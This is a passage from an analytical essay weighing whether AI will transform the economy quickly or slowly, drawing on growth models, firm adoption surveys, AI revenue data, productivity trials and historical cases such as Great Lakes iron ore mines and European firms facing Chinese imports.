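They expect regulation to resemble the control of nuclear weapons, which has slowed their spread without stopping it, more than the strict rules on nuclear power. They also cite England's attempt to keep the machines of the Industrial Revolution to itself. From the 1780s it banned skilled workers from leaving and manufacturers from exporting machinery, but smugglers got workers and machines out, and by the 1840s the government had given up.

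However, England was trying to stop foreigners from using machines that its own factories were free to use. Narayanan and Kapoor are thinking of rules that keep AI out of a country's own hospitals or banks, and a government can enforce those much more easily. Erdil and Besiroglu argue more convincingly that such rules would become very expensive. A country growing at 30% a year is almost 14 times as rich after ten years, while one growing at 2% is only about a fifth richer. Few governments would want to fall that far behind a rival. But this pressure starts only once some country is growing that fast, so it doesn't explain why the first country would relax its rules.

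Even if each objection is unlikely to be decisive, there can still be a high chance that at least one of them is. If five objections each had an independent 20% chance of being decisive, the chance that at least one was decisive would be 67%. Erdil and Besiroglu argue that the chances are not independent, because very capable AI would help get around many obstacles at once. They conclude that explosive growth this century is about as likely as not if AGI arrives this century, and that a probability below 20% would be unreasonable. They note that Tom Davidson, who studied the question in 2021, gave it 30%.

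The models assume most of what sceptics doubt. Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*, a debate in which Besiroglu took part, concerns AI that could run companies, conduct experiments and direct films. Perhaps the best objection is that even AI this good would depend on factories and power stations that take years to build. Erdil and Besiroglu reply that China has sustained growth of about 10% a year, with a peak of about 15%, so explosive growth would need only twice the peak rate that China reached without AGI. But China grew partly by copying technology and methods from richer countries, which is easier than developing new ones.

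Not every model of AGI predicts that growth will keep accelerating. In Restrepo's *We Won't be Missed* (2025), growth eventually depends on how fast computing power expands, and workers' share of income falls towards zero. Growth would be explosive only if computing power kept expanding at an explosive rate.

Byrnes's *Applying traditional economic thinking to AGI* (2025) reaches a more extreme conclusion without a formal model. Economists expect a larger workforce to find new things to do, which keeps labour valuable, and they expect manufactured goods to get cheaper as companies make more of them. Byrnes points out that AGI would be both. Companies would hurry to make more of it when its price was high and to find new uses for it when its price was low. He thinks neither process would stop until growth was far above 100% a year, and concedes that this contradicts everything economists know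 about how fast economies grow.

### Research inside a few companies

The obstacles to adoption matter much less if only a few companies have to adopt. An AI developer knows what its own systems can do, has plenty of engineers and would gain a lot from faster research. If AI could do much of that research, it might improve rapidly while most banks and hospitals were still deciding whether to buy an older version. After years in which AI had seemed to spread slowly, those banks and hospitals might then be able to hire the kind of AI worker that Byrnes describes.

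How abruptly growth would rise depends on how much each improvement in AI speeds up the next. Suppose a developer would need a year to build a new AI model at its current research speed, and each model makes its research 20% faster. After ten models, which would take about five years, research would be running at six times its original speed. If the percentage gain instead halved with each model (20%, then 10%, then 5%), research would never reach one and a half times its original speed.

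The agents that Kapoor and colleagues tested in 2026 could do the engineering in AI research but made little progress on the research questions. A year earlier, in *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes had predicted that language models would remain research aids, like search engines, and would not become independent researchers. The test fits his prediction about independent research better than his comparison to search engines, since no search engine can do days of engineering alone.

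An AI system with many good research ideas would still have to test them. To find out whether an idea improves an AI model, a developer usually has to train a model that uses it, which takes time and expensive chips.

Another objection is that developers can't improve AI much without customers. *Lab vs. Life*, an analysis of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, reads them as arguing that each round of progress has to wait until people have widely used the results of the last one, because developers learn from real use. It also gives the usual reply that developers can improve some skills, such as programming, in the laboratory. AI that became superhuman at programming might also pick up general skills, such as planning, and then learn other work quickly. The agents' success at engineering supports the claim about programming. It is much less clear whether the skills would carry over to jobs such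 as running a hospital ward.

Patel doubts that AI developers themselves expect to automate their research soon. They pay for elaborate exercises that teach their models to browse the web or build financial models in Excel. He argues that they wouldn't bother if they were about to have an automated researcher that could solve the problem of learning on the job. But developers who expect to have one soon might still have good reasons to pay for these exercises. Patel concedes that teaching a common skill once can be more efficient than having every copy of a model learn it for each customer. Developers also need something to sell in the meantime.

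Byrnes expects a jump for a different reason. He thinks researchers will find a new kind of AI that learns more like the human brain and needs far less computing power. He estimates that once it could do anything impressive, researchers would need at most about 30 person-years of further work, and no more than two calendar years, to make it far better than people at nearly everything. Companies might not have started selling it by then, so the speed of adoption would be irrelevant. His main evidence is the human brain, which shows that such learning is possible, but not that people will find out how to build it or that the last steps will be easy if they do.

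### Quick progress, uncertain sales

Some people expect rapid progress in AI without expecting the economy to change abruptly. Patel himself thinks that AI's ability to learn on the job will improve gradually, and that competitors will soon copy whichever company makes the first advance. He therefore doesn't expect that company to get far ahead.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, takes another intermediate position. In a February 2026 interview, Patel asked him why Anthropic wasn't buying computing power more aggressively, given Amodei's prediction that a data centre could one day be a "country of geniuses". According to Fortune (2026), Amodei replied that he was confident the technology would be ready soon, but less certain when it would start to make money. He said even a slight miscalculation could ruin the company. For example, a developer might order $100 billion of computing power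 for next year because it expects sales of $120 billion. If customers adopt the technology a year later than expected and sales reach only $40 billion, the developer will be $60 billion short, even if the technology is as good as it predicted.

According to the LessWrong commentary, Amodei also said that AGI hadn't arrived, and that everyone would know if a country of geniuses existed. He thought the main difficulty with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, was getting people to install it. As a seller of AI, he has an obvious interest in blaming customers' hesitation. But he was also limiting Anthropic's spending because of that hesitation, which would lose the company business if customers adopted AI faster than he feared.

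## Whether AI use is shallow because firms are slow or because AI falls short

Patel thinks most firms get little out of AI because it still can't do enough, while Narayanan thinks they are slow to use what it can already do. If Patel is right, use should jump once AI improves enough, but if Narayanan is right, better AI will make little difference for years. Surveys, payment records and trials offer some evidence for both views, though the surveys give different figures for how many firms use AI.

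### How many firms use AI

The Census Bureau regularly asks American businesses whether they use AI. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) reports that 18% did around the turn of 2026. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports that 69% of firms did, based on a survey of senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia in the same months.

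Two other figures lie in between. One comes from a telephone survey of British businesses, described in the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026* (2026). *Nearly half of real estate businesses now use AI, government survey finds* (Ingham, 2026) reports that the share using AI rose from 16% to 32% in a year. The other comes from Ramp, which provides corporate payment cards and can see what its customers buy. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) puts Ramp's figure at 55.9% for September 2026.

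| Figure | Who | When | What counts as using AI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau, from Bonney and colleagues | American employers outside farming | November 2025 to January 2026 | Use in any business function in the past two weeks | 18% of firms, or 32% weighted by employment |
| British government, from Ingham | A representative sample of 3,503 businesses | January to April 2026 | Use of at least one AI technology | 32% |
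| Ramp, from Benaich | More than 85,000 American businesses that use Ramp | September 2026 | A payment for an AI product or service that month | 55.9% |
| Yotzov and colleagues | Senior executives at nearly 6,000 firms in four countries | November 2025 to January 2026 | The executive reports that the firm uses AI | 69% |

Weighting by employment can change the measured adoption rate a lot. Suppose an economy has nine firms with 10 employees each and one firm with 910, and only the large one uses AI. Then 10% of firms use AI, but the employment-weighted figure is 91%, even if hardly any of the large firm's employees use it.

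*Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a note for the Federal Reserve, attributes a considerable share of the gap between the Census figure and the executives' answers to firm size. About 95% of American firms have fewer than 50 employees, while firms with 250 or more employ over half of the workforce. But size can't be the main reason, because weighting the Census figure by employment closes only 14 points of the 60-point gap. It brings the figure to 32%, compared with 78% for the American executives' answers weighted the same way.

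Differences in the questions and in who answers them probably explain more of it. The Census Bureau asks about the past two weeks, and Allen suggests that some businesses may take the question to mean substantial use. About a tenth of those who answer say they don't know. Senior executives may feel pressure to say that their firm uses AI. Until November 2025, the Census question covered only AI used "in producing goods or services". When the bureau widened it to any business function, the reported rate of AI use among manufacturers more than doubled.

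Ramp's customers are not typical American businesses, and a payment is only a rough sign of use. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) points out that Ramp's index misses free tools and AI features built into other software. The index also counts subscriptions that nobody uses.

The surveys also give different impressions of how fast AI use is growing. The British figure doubled in a year, but the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that American use stayed between 17 and 20% from December to May, ending at 19.8%. Firms with fewer than 20 employees showed no significant change.

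### How much they use it

Over two thirds of the executives in the four-country survey used AI in a typical week, but for only 1.5 hours on average, which is less than 4% of a 40-hour week. About nine in ten said AI had not changed their firm's headcount over the previous three years, and about as many said it had not changed sales per employee. They expected AI to raise productivity by a total of 1.4% over the next three years.

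The hours an executive spends using AI are a poor guide to how much programmers or call-centre staff use it. Executives' answers about the whole firm are more informative, though an executive can't easily know how the firm would have done without AI and might miss a gain of 1%.

Other surveys also find that use is light. Allen cites one in which 41% of American workers used generative AI at work in November 2025, but only 12% used it every day. In the Census data, 57% of the firms that used AI did so in three or fewer business functions, and only 2% of firms had cut jobs because of AI. In a June 2026 survey by the ONS, the British statistics office, 10% of businesses that had at least ten employees and used AI said they used it extensively.

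Workers did start using generative AI quickly. *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (2024), by Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming, finds that it spread at work about as fast as the personal computer had, counting from each technology's first mass-market product. Matching that pace was easier for AI, because a firm in the early 1980s had to buy an expensive machine for each worker, while most office workers in 2023 could open ChatGPT for free on a computer they already had. The comparison also counts people who use the technology only occasionally.

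AI agents don't yet seem to do much work without human supervision. If they did, they should be as busy on Sunday as on Tuesday, and Sunday should account for about a seventh of the week's use, or 14%. *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data* (Stevens, 2026) measures Sunday's share using Ramp's records of tokens, the small pieces of text that language models process and AI companies charge for. That share was 9.8% in late 2025 and fell to 6.3% by the third quarter of 2026, about the same as Sunday's share of card payments.

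Stevens concludes that employees still start and supervise most AI use, but the fall is harder to interpret. The first heavy users may have been enthusiasts who worked at weekends, and their share of the total would shrink as ordinary office workers joined them. Meanwhile, the number of agents working alone could have grown, but not enough to show up in the total.

A few firms use AI very heavily. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) reports that the top 1% of Ramp's businesses spent a median of $10,200 per employee on AI in October 2026, compared with $16.32 at the median business. The top 1% account for 80% of the revenue that goes to OpenAI and Anthropic, and they are mostly venture-backed start-ups in technology, finance and technical services. Engineering teams accounted for 72% of the spending that Ramp could assign to a department.

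Most firms barely use AI, while a few spend about as much on it as on salaries, so almost no firm is close to the average. These few firms show that slow adoption isn't inevitable, but their work may suit AI unusually well. A programmer can run code to see whether it works, whereas a firm may need months to find out whether an AI system's advice about a merger was good.

### What AI could do by late 2026

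Many of these surveys date from when AI agents were much less capable. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in a 2025 paper of the same name, measures how often agents do real freelance projects at least as well as the professionals whom clients had paid to do them. In October 2025, the best agent matched or beat the professionals on 2.5% of projects. By November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3%, as Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

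When the executives said that AI had not affected their firms, the best agent had recently succeeded at only one in 40 such projects. Their answers fit Patel's view that AI wasn't good enough, but they are weak evidence of how firms will treat an agent that succeeds at two in five.

An agent that usually fails can still be worth using. Suppose a freelancer charges $600 for a job, an agent costs $20 to run, and checking the agent's work costs $100. The firm tries the agent first and hires the freelancer only if the result is no good:

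| Share of jobs the agent gets right | Average cost per job |
|---|---|
| 2.5% (best agent in October 2025) | $705 |
| 21% (Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra) | $594 |
| 41.3% (Claude Fable 5.2) | $472 |

At a 2.5% success rate, trying the agent first costs more than hiring the freelancer directly. At 21% it saves $6, which few managers would bother with, and at 41.3% it saves $128. But if checking the work takes a specialist and costs $300, trying the agent first costs $672 on average even at 41.3%, which is more than the freelancer charges.

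In this example, an agent's success rate can rise from 2.5% to 21% with almost no effect on what a sensible firm does. If the rate then doubles, the agent becomes clearly worth using for jobs that are cheap to check. AI could therefore be improving rapidly during 2026 and still be lightly used, even if firms quickly adopt any tool worth using.

The index probably overstates what agents could do inside a firm. Clients prepare freelance projects for outsiders, so each project comes with a brief and the files needed to complete it. The index therefore hardly tests the ability to learn on the job, which Patel thinks AI lacks.

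### What AI companies earn

Patel tests whether AI is good enough by comparing what AI companies earn with what the world spends on wages. Companies often report their revenue as a run rate, which extrapolates recent revenue to a full year. Anthropic's was about $81 billion at the end of October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). A month later, OpenAI's was $50 billion, according to Landymore's *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (2026).

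The two companies together earn about $131 billion a year, which is less than half a percent of the world's wages even on a low estimate of $30 trillion. By Patel's test, AI is still far from being able to replace workers in general.

The test can underestimate how much work AI does, because revenue also depends on price. If AI did work for which people would charge $5 trillion, but competition forced AI companies to charge 2% of that, they would earn only $100 billion, and the test would wrongly indicate that AI was doing very little. But executives would almost certainly notice AI doing that much work, and nine in ten reported no effect. The test is therefore probably right for now, though it will become less reliable if AI gets both better and cheaper.

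Falling prices are already making AI revenue harder to interpret, because spending can barely grow while use rises quickly. Kharazian found that spending on AI rose by 1.65% in October 2026, while the average price per token fell by 21%. If both figures cover the same purchases, businesses used about 29% more tokens than in September (1.0165 divided by 0.79).

Revenue growth is a better guide than revenue level to whether firms are responding to better AI. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts the two companies' combined revenue run rate at $30 billion at the start of 2026 and $105 billion in August. It then rose roughly 25% to $131 billion over about three months, which is fast by most standards but much slower than before. Narayanan's view that firms are slow to adopt AI fits poorly with the first part of the year, when customers more than tripled their spending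 in eight months. It fits the autumn better, because revenue growth slowed even though agents kept improving.

For OpenAI, at least, the slowdown may have a simpler explanation. Its revenue had been flat for two months, and Landymore reports that insiders blamed the disappointing debut of its newest model, GPT-6.2. If customers spend more when a new model is much better and hold back when it isn't, they are responding to what AI can do, as Patel would expect. Some of OpenAI's customers may also have gone to Anthropic.

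### Faster workers, slower teams

Workers can be wrong about whether AI helps them. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial run for METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems. The participants were 16 experienced programmers who had worked on their software projects for five years on average. They supplied 246 real tasks, and the researchers decided at random whether they could use AI for each.

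Tasks took the programmers 19% longer with AI than without it. Before starting, they had expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24%, and afterwards they still thought it had cut it by 20%.

The trial covered a small group of skilled programmers using AI tools from early 2025 on software they already knew very well. Newcomers to that software would have had more to gain from help. The trial is therefore better evidence about how well people judge AI's effect on their own work than about what AI can do now. If skilled programmers could be wrong about whether AI sped them up or slowed them down, surveys that ask workers how much time it saves them deserve little trust. Firms may also have bought tools that didn't help, which surveys would count as successful adoption.

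METR's follow-up of February 2026 doesn't settle whether newer tools changed the result. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, reports that the results differed between the original programmers and new recruits, and that METR itself called part of its evidence "very weak". One difficulty is that programmers who gain a lot from AI may refuse to join a trial that forbids it for half of the tasks, or may keep the tasks best suited to AI out of the trial, which would then underestimate the gain. This problem gets worse as AI gets more useful.

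Individual gains also may not reach the team. *Vibe Coding* describes records from Faros AI, which tracks how engineering teams work, on 22,000 programmers in 4,000 teams. By May 2026, individuals were still getting more done, but code review time, bugs and incidents had all grown several times faster than their output.

One would expect this if AI speeds up one step in a chain of work and leaves people to do the rest, as in Narayanan's account of software engineering. But AI can still save time overall even if the time spent reviewing grows quickly. Suppose AI saves a programmer six hours of coding a week and raises reviewing from two hours to five. Reviewing has grown by 150%, but the programmer still saves three hours a week. The records also don't come from a randomised trial, and teams that adopted AI may have been under pressure to release software faster anyway.

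People can also waste good advice from AI. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues gave radiologists an AI's predictions for some cases but not others. The predictions did not reliably improve their diagnoses. The radiologists gave the AI's reading too little weight compared with their own and treated it as an independent second opinion, although both readings drew partly on the same image. The researchers concluded that unless radiologists could correct these mistakes, it would usually be better to give each case to either the AI or a radiologist than to both.

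Neither explanation fully fits this case. The AI was good enough to help, and the radiologists used it as soon as they had it, but they used it badly. Better AI might not fix that, but a hospital could by letting the AI handle some cases alone, though only if the law allows it and patients accept it.

### The reasons firms give

Firms don't often name the obstacles that Narayanan emphasises. In the ONS survey, 41% of businesses with at least ten employees said that nothing had prevented or delayed their adoption of AI in the previous three months. Many of those that reported a problem named a lack of expertise, including about 18% of all businesses with 100 to 249 employees. Between 7% and 14% named cost, depending on the size of the business. Fewer mentioned regulation or employees' concerns.

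British businesses surveyed earlier put more emphasis on usefulness. The reasons they most often gave ONS for not using AI were difficulty finding a use for it, cost and lack of expertise. In the 2021 survey that McElheran and colleagues analysed, American manufacturers also cited cost and having no use for AI. Technopolis, a consultancy that worked on the British government's 2025 survey, found that 80% of businesses neither used AI nor planned to.

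A manager can say "no use for it" after testing AI carefully or without ever having tried it, so the answer doesn't clearly support Patel, even though it sounds like a complaint about what AI can do. The seaweed farmers in Indonesia would presumably have said they had no use for advice on pod size. A small building firm may be right that a chatbot can't lay bricks but not know that it could write the firm's quotes.

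Businesses rarely complain about regulation, but this counts only partly against Narayanan. He expects the law to slow AI mainly in consequential work, such as medicine, which most businesses do not do. A business that has never tried to automate a regulated task also has no reason to name regulation as an obstacle.

ONS has also found that firms with stronger management practices are more likely to adopt AI. This suggests that some firms with weaker management would benefit from AI but haven't adopted it, since AI has the same capabilities whoever manages the firm. But well-managed firms may have more digital records and more office work, which would make AI more useful to them.

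### When similar workers make different choices

Comparing people who do the same work better separates the two explanations. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) used a national survey that asked American workers which of their occupation's ten most important tasks they regularly did and which they had used generative AI for. AI helped with many kinds of tasks, but for most of them, fewer than half of the workers who did the task used it.

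The share of people who use AI for a task should depend on how well AI does it, from almost no one if it is useless to almost everyone if it is excellent. If 40% of the people who do a task use AI for it, AI can evidently help some of them, so missing capability can't be the whole reason the other 60% don't use it.

In the same survey, technical capability predicts use poorly. Economists have scored tasks by how much AI should be able to affect them, and these scores explain between 7 and 44% of the differences in use, depending on the score. Clerical workers use AI less than the scores predict. Bick and colleagues suggest that some lack technical skills or face rules on privacy and compliance. Workers with a lot of freedom over how they do their jobs use it more than predicted. They can start using AI without asking anyone, and may keep the time it saves.

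This last pattern is the clearest support for the view that AI use is shallow because firms are slow, and it again points to misaligned incentives. Employees have little reason to look for ways to save time if their boss fills every saved hour with more work. But the survey can't show how often this happens, because jobs with more freedom also tend to involve more writing and analysis, and the scores may not fully capture that difference.

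Patel could reply that the workers aren't doing the same task. "Prepare reports" may mean summarising public documents in one office and reconciling three unreliable databases in another, and AI may be good at only the first. Similarly, Suri found that Kenyan maize farmers gained very different amounts from the same seed. People may also use AI when it doesn't help them, as METR's programmers did.

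Researchers could settle much of this with a trial that gives AI and a few weeks of training to randomly chosen workers who don't use it, then measures their output instead of relying on what they report. If the new users gain as much as existing users, habit or ignorance had been holding them back. If they gain nothing and drop the tool, they were right not to use it.

### Growth in firms that already have AI

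Firms that have had AI for a while are using much more of it. *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) examines the records of ChatGPT Enterprise, which OpenAI sells to organisations. Three of the five authors work for OpenAI, and the other two are professors it paid as contractors. OpenAI benefits if people think customers keep finding new uses for its product, but few outsiders could have obtained such detailed data.

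The number of tokens that ChatGPT Enterprise produced rose about sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026, and about fourfold among firms that already had it in June. Those firms therefore accounted for about half of the increase. If the total was 100 in June, they added about 300 by March, and new customers added another 300.

A fourfold rise in tokens doesn't necessarily mean four times as much work, because a newer model may write longer answers. But the rise does suggest that firms were not already using AI for everything it could do for them. They may have been slow to find uses, as Narayanan would expect, or AI may have become useful for more things, as Patel would expect.

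The timing of growth in use helps distinguish these explanations. If firms were mainly learning, each firm's use should depend on how long it had had the product, so use at a firm that joined in early 2024 would grow fastest about a year before use at one that joined in early 2025. Chatterji and colleagues found instead that use began growing faster in all groups at once in early 2026, regardless of when they had joined. Something that affected all customers at the same time must have caused this, and an improvement in the product is an obvious candidate. Other candidates are a change in OpenAI's prices or a wave of publicity that made managers press their staff to use AI.

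So the acceleration supports Patel's view, although the earlier growth could still have come from learning. Better models and learning can also work together, because a better model gives every customer new things to try, and customers with the staff and habits to try them benefit first.

American public companies that bought ChatGPT Enterprise were much larger than those that did not. The median buyer had revenue of about $2.3 billion and 2,934 employees, compared with $210 million and 424 employees for the median non-buyer. Buyers had also spent more per employee on research, and on selling and administration, in the years before the purchase. Chatterji and colleagues take this as a sign that AI depends on complementary investment, which larger and better-organised firms have already made.

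However, spending on selling and administration consists largely of office salaries. A firm that spends a lot on it has many people who write emails and reports, which is what ChatGPT does best, so the link may show only that such firms had more use for the product. Some companies counted as non-buyers may have used a competitor's AI. Large firms also used ChatGPT less per employee once they had it, which counts against the view that they are the best prepared.

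The gap between firms seems to be widening. PYMNTS's *Corporate America's Top 1% Spend $7,400 Per Employee on AI* (2026) reports that the top 1% of spenders paid a median of $7,400 per employee in July 2026. Kharazian found that the figure for October was $10,200, a rise of 38% in three months. It rose by 9% in October, while the top 10% of spenders paid about the same as the month before and the median business raised its spending by 93 cents. An improvement in AI should have reached all of these firms, yet only those that already spent the most responded strongly. Either AI is most useful for the kind of work they do, or they had already done the hiring and redesign that the rest had not.

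Customer support may help show whether AI use is shallow because firms are slow or because AI falls short. It accounted for 0.8% of the classified spending on Ramp in June and 13.3% in October. Companies outside technology also answer customers' questions, and they can compare an AI agent's results with those of their staff. If support agents spread to ordinary retailers and insurers within a year or two, the earlier delay was probably due to what AI could not yet do. If agents do the job well and cheaply for the top 1% of firms but remain uncommon elsewhere, it will be much harder to deny that the other firms are slow to adopt them.

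## Whether competition and new firms force adoption

A slow firm can hold back an economy only while it keeps its customers. If established banks and insurers won't reorganise around AI, rivals that do might take their business, and AI could spread faster than the established firms change. How much faster depends on how strongly competition pushes established firms to adopt AI and how quickly new firms can grow.

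Replacement can take a long time too. Suppose firms built around a new tool have 1% of a market, and the ratio of their sales to those of the old firms doubles every two years. They will need just over 13 years to reach half the market. Even if the ratio doubles every year, they will need almost seven, which is close to the 7.8 years that the innovations Mansfield studied took on average to reach half of the existing firms.

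Harvey Leibenstein argued in 1966 that firms with little competition tolerate waste, which he called X-inefficiency. Economists had usually measured the harm of monopoly by the sales lost to high prices, and one estimate put that harm at about 0.08% of national income. Leibenstein thought slack management cost far more.

The economics writer Nicholas Decker restates the idea so that it depends less on managers being lazy. Copying a neighbour is cheap, but finding a new method is expensive, and the firm that pays for the search keeps only part of the benefit. Extra profit also matters less to an owner who is already comfortable. Someone who makes $2 million a year may not want to risk a bad year for another $200,000, while someone facing bankruptcy has little to lose by trying a new method. On this account, competition helps most when it comes from outsiders with different methods.

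This may be why the football makers of Sialkot could compete for export orders and still ignore a die that cut their costs. Nearly all their rivals used the old die too. The one large firm that bought the new die on its own saved about 1% of its costs, which was too little to take many customers from the others.

### Foreign ore and the Great Lakes mines

Iron ore is the best-documented case of competition changing a sheltered industry. Schmitz (2005), in *What Determines Productivity?*, studied mines in the United States and Canada that had supplied the steelworks around the Great Lakes for nearly a century without foreign competition.

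High shipping costs had protected local mines. In 1994, for example, Brazilian ore pellets sold for $38.03 a ton in Europe, including $6.50 for ocean freight, while freight to Chicago cost $24.35. A Brazilian mine would have earned more in Chicago only if the price there was above $55.88 (38.03 − 6.50 + 24.35). Local mines could therefore charge up to 47% more than the European price before Brazilian mines had a reason to sell in Chicago instead.

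In the early 1980s, a slump in steel production lowered iron ore prices in Europe. In Chicago, Brazilian pellets went from costing over 20% more than local ones to over 20% less. Owners mothballed a quarter of Minnesota's mines and temporarily closed the rest while they considered shutting them for good.

Output per hour in American iron ore mining hardly changed during the 1970s, but it doubled between 1980 and 1987. In Canada's mines, total factor productivity fell at first, then rose to 48% above its 1981 level by 1989, and the mines in both countries kept their market.

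New technology explains little of this, since there was no major advance and investment was at record lows relative to output. Closing the worst mines never accounted for more than 7% of Minnesota's gain. Schmitz attributes most of the improvement to changes in work rules. Before the crisis, machine operators were not allowed to change a fuse or tighten a bolt, and repair workers belonged to nearly 30 job categories, each with its own tasks. Machines stood idle until the right person arrived, while furnaces and trucks kept burning fuel. At Minntac, Minnesota's largest mine, repair work fell from at least half of all hours to about 28% after the rules changed.

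In 1986, new owners abruptly scrapped similar work rules at Robe River, an Australian mine, even though its industry was not in crisis. Over the next five years, output rose by about 75% and output per hour tripled. So a change of owner can have the same effect as a threat from abroad. But no other Australian mine challenged its work rules for many more years, which suggests that a rival's success is not enough to make others follow.

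The North American mines responded to a threat to their survival, and ordinary competition may have much less effect. American steelmakers also had a terrible decade and had far better new technology to adopt than the mines did, yet their output per hour rose by 63% from 1980 to 1988, compared with 103% in iron ore. Schmitz points out that nobody doubted the steel industry would survive in some form.

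The mines also made changes that cost little. One manager told the Wall Street Journal that his mine was "hesitant to buy new equipment" because demand was uncertain. A firm in trouble may drop a bad rule immediately but postpone the training and redesign that AI requires.

A new local competitor had made no difference. Inland Steel opened a mine in Minnesota in the late 1970s, but the mine had to be where the ore was and operated under essentially the same union contract and taxes as the existing mines.

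The mines' reasons for keeping rules that wasted so much money are hard to explain. Even if workers valued their idle time, that wouldn't explain why they would want the machines to be idle too. Schmitz suggests that workers, managers and local towns may have been unable to agree on how to divide the gains, or to trust each other to keep a bargain. Greenwood and Weiss (2018) later modeled the mines in *Mining Surplus*, with business and unions sharing the industry's profits until competition arrives. The conflict resembles the one between owners and cutters in Sialkot, except that everyone at the mines knew about the rules.

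### Why a sheltered firm may refuse to switch

A firm sheltered from competition may also have a sound financial reason to keep its old methods. New technology often interrupts production, and a firm with a high profit margin loses more on each sale it misses (Holmes, Levine and Schmitz, 2012, *Monopoly and the Incentive to Innovate When Adoption Involves Switchover Disruptions*).

Suppose two factories each sell 100,000 units a year. A new process would save either of them $1 a unit for five years, but each would first have to stop production for long enough to lose 30,000 sales:

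| | Factory with close rivals | Sheltered factory |
|---|---|---|
| Profit per unit | $10 | $20 |
| Profit lost during the switch | $300,000 | $600,000 |
| Savings over the next five years | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Net gain from switching | $200,000 | −$100,000 |

The sheltered factory should keep the old process, although it would save just as much per unit as the other one.

The result holds only if the disruption is serious. If the switch only raised the cost of those 30,000 units by $5 each, both factories would keep selling, lose $150,000 and still gain overall. Clement (2008), in *Creative Disruption*, gives Boeing's 787 as an example of a serious disruption. Boeing asked its suppliers to preassemble large sections of the aircraft. They fell behind, and Boeing had to delay a plane for which it had 817 orders.

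Earlier theories disagreed about whether monopoly weakens the incentive to innovate. Kenneth Arrow argued in 1962 that a monopolist has less reason to innovate because it restricts output and so has fewer units over which to spread the cost. Richard Gilbert and David Newbery replied in 1982 that a monopolist may buy an invention to keep it from a rival. As Clement explains, a large enough disruption reverses Gilbert and Newbery's result. Disruption can come from people as well as machines. At Robe River, resistance to the new rules shut the mine for parts of the first year.

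However, the conclusion can change if customers don't come back after a stoppage. If the factory with close rivals permanently lost a tenth of its sales, it would miss $500,000 of profit over the five years, on top of the $300,000 lost during the switch. It would save only $450,000, leaving it $350,000 worse off. The survey experiment with Italian firms is also evidence against the conclusion, since firms with large markups were among those that raised their plans for robots the most.

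The model suggests that high margins should matter little for AI adoption when a firm can try a tool in one team while everyone else works as before. They should matter more when the firm has to rebuild its main operations, as a bank would if it replaced its payment system.

### Chinese imports and European firms

Iron ore was one industry under extreme pressure. In *Trade Induced Technical Change?* (2015), Bloom, Draca and Van Reenen looked for a similar effect across twelve European countries as imports from China grew from 1996 to 2007. To isolate the effect of imports, they used the removal of textile quotas after China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001.

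Firms that faced more Chinese competition acquired more computers per worker, became more productive and produced more patents. Less advanced firms shrank and were more likely to close. Chinese competition accounted for about 15% of Europe's technological upgrading from 2000 to 2007, split about equally between changes within firms and the shift of employment towards more advanced firms. Pressure on existing firms to change therefore explains only about 7 or 8% of the upgrading. Estimates that allow for offshoring and other influences on trade are two to four times larger.

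The effect on a typical firm was also modest. A 10-percentage-point rise in Chinese imports in a firm's industry was associated with 3.6% more spending on IT and 2.6% higher total factor productivity, according to NBER's *The Impact of Chinese Imports on Innovation, IT, and Productivity* (2011), a summary of an earlier draft. Imports from rich countries had little or no effect on technology, so exposure to trade alone is not enough to drive adoption.

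The result for patents is now in doubt. Campbell and Mau (2020), in *On “Trade Induced Technical Change”*, found coding errors in an important check of it. With the errors corrected, Chinese competition had either no significant effect on patents or a negative one.

They also object to the original study's practice of adding one to every firm's patent count to deal with firms that had none. From 2000 to 2005, average patents per textile firm fell by 94% both in the sectors most exposed to China (from 0.72 to 0.042) and in the others (from 1.97 to 0.11). Much of the fall occurred because recent applications were still pending. After adding one, the fall is 39% in the exposed sectors and 63% in the others, which makes the firms facing China look more inventive than the rest.

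Bloom, Draca and van Reenen reply that the critique concerns one of their nine results. The others cover IT, productivity and the shift towards more advanced firms. For adoption, the results on computers matter more than those on patents, because a firm can use new technology without inventing any. The study is still reasonable evidence that competition speeds up adoption, but the effect it found is far too small to make slow firms change quickly.

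### Start-ups built around AI

New firms have no old routines to abandon. *AI-Native Firms* (Kim and Koning, 2026) compares start-ups built around AI with others of the same age and industry. The start-ups came from Y Combinator, an American programme that funds and advises start-ups, and from a broader group of firms with venture capital.

The AI-native firms were 25% smaller. Their share of engineers was 13% greater, while their shares of managers and entry-level workers were each about 15% lower. Their hierarchies were flatter by half a level of seniority. Investors valued them about as highly as the others, which implies that each employee created more value.

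The 25% gap comes from the nearly 2,900 Y Combinator firms. HRD's *Will AI-native firms require fewer workers?*, a trade-press report on the study, gives a gap of only 12% for the broader group. If valuations are equal, a 25% gap implies a third more value per employee, while a 12% gap implies 14% more. Valuations are also forecasts, and investors excited about AI may pay too much. Kim and Koning compared start-ups with each other, so their results don't show that AI-native firms are taking business from established ones.

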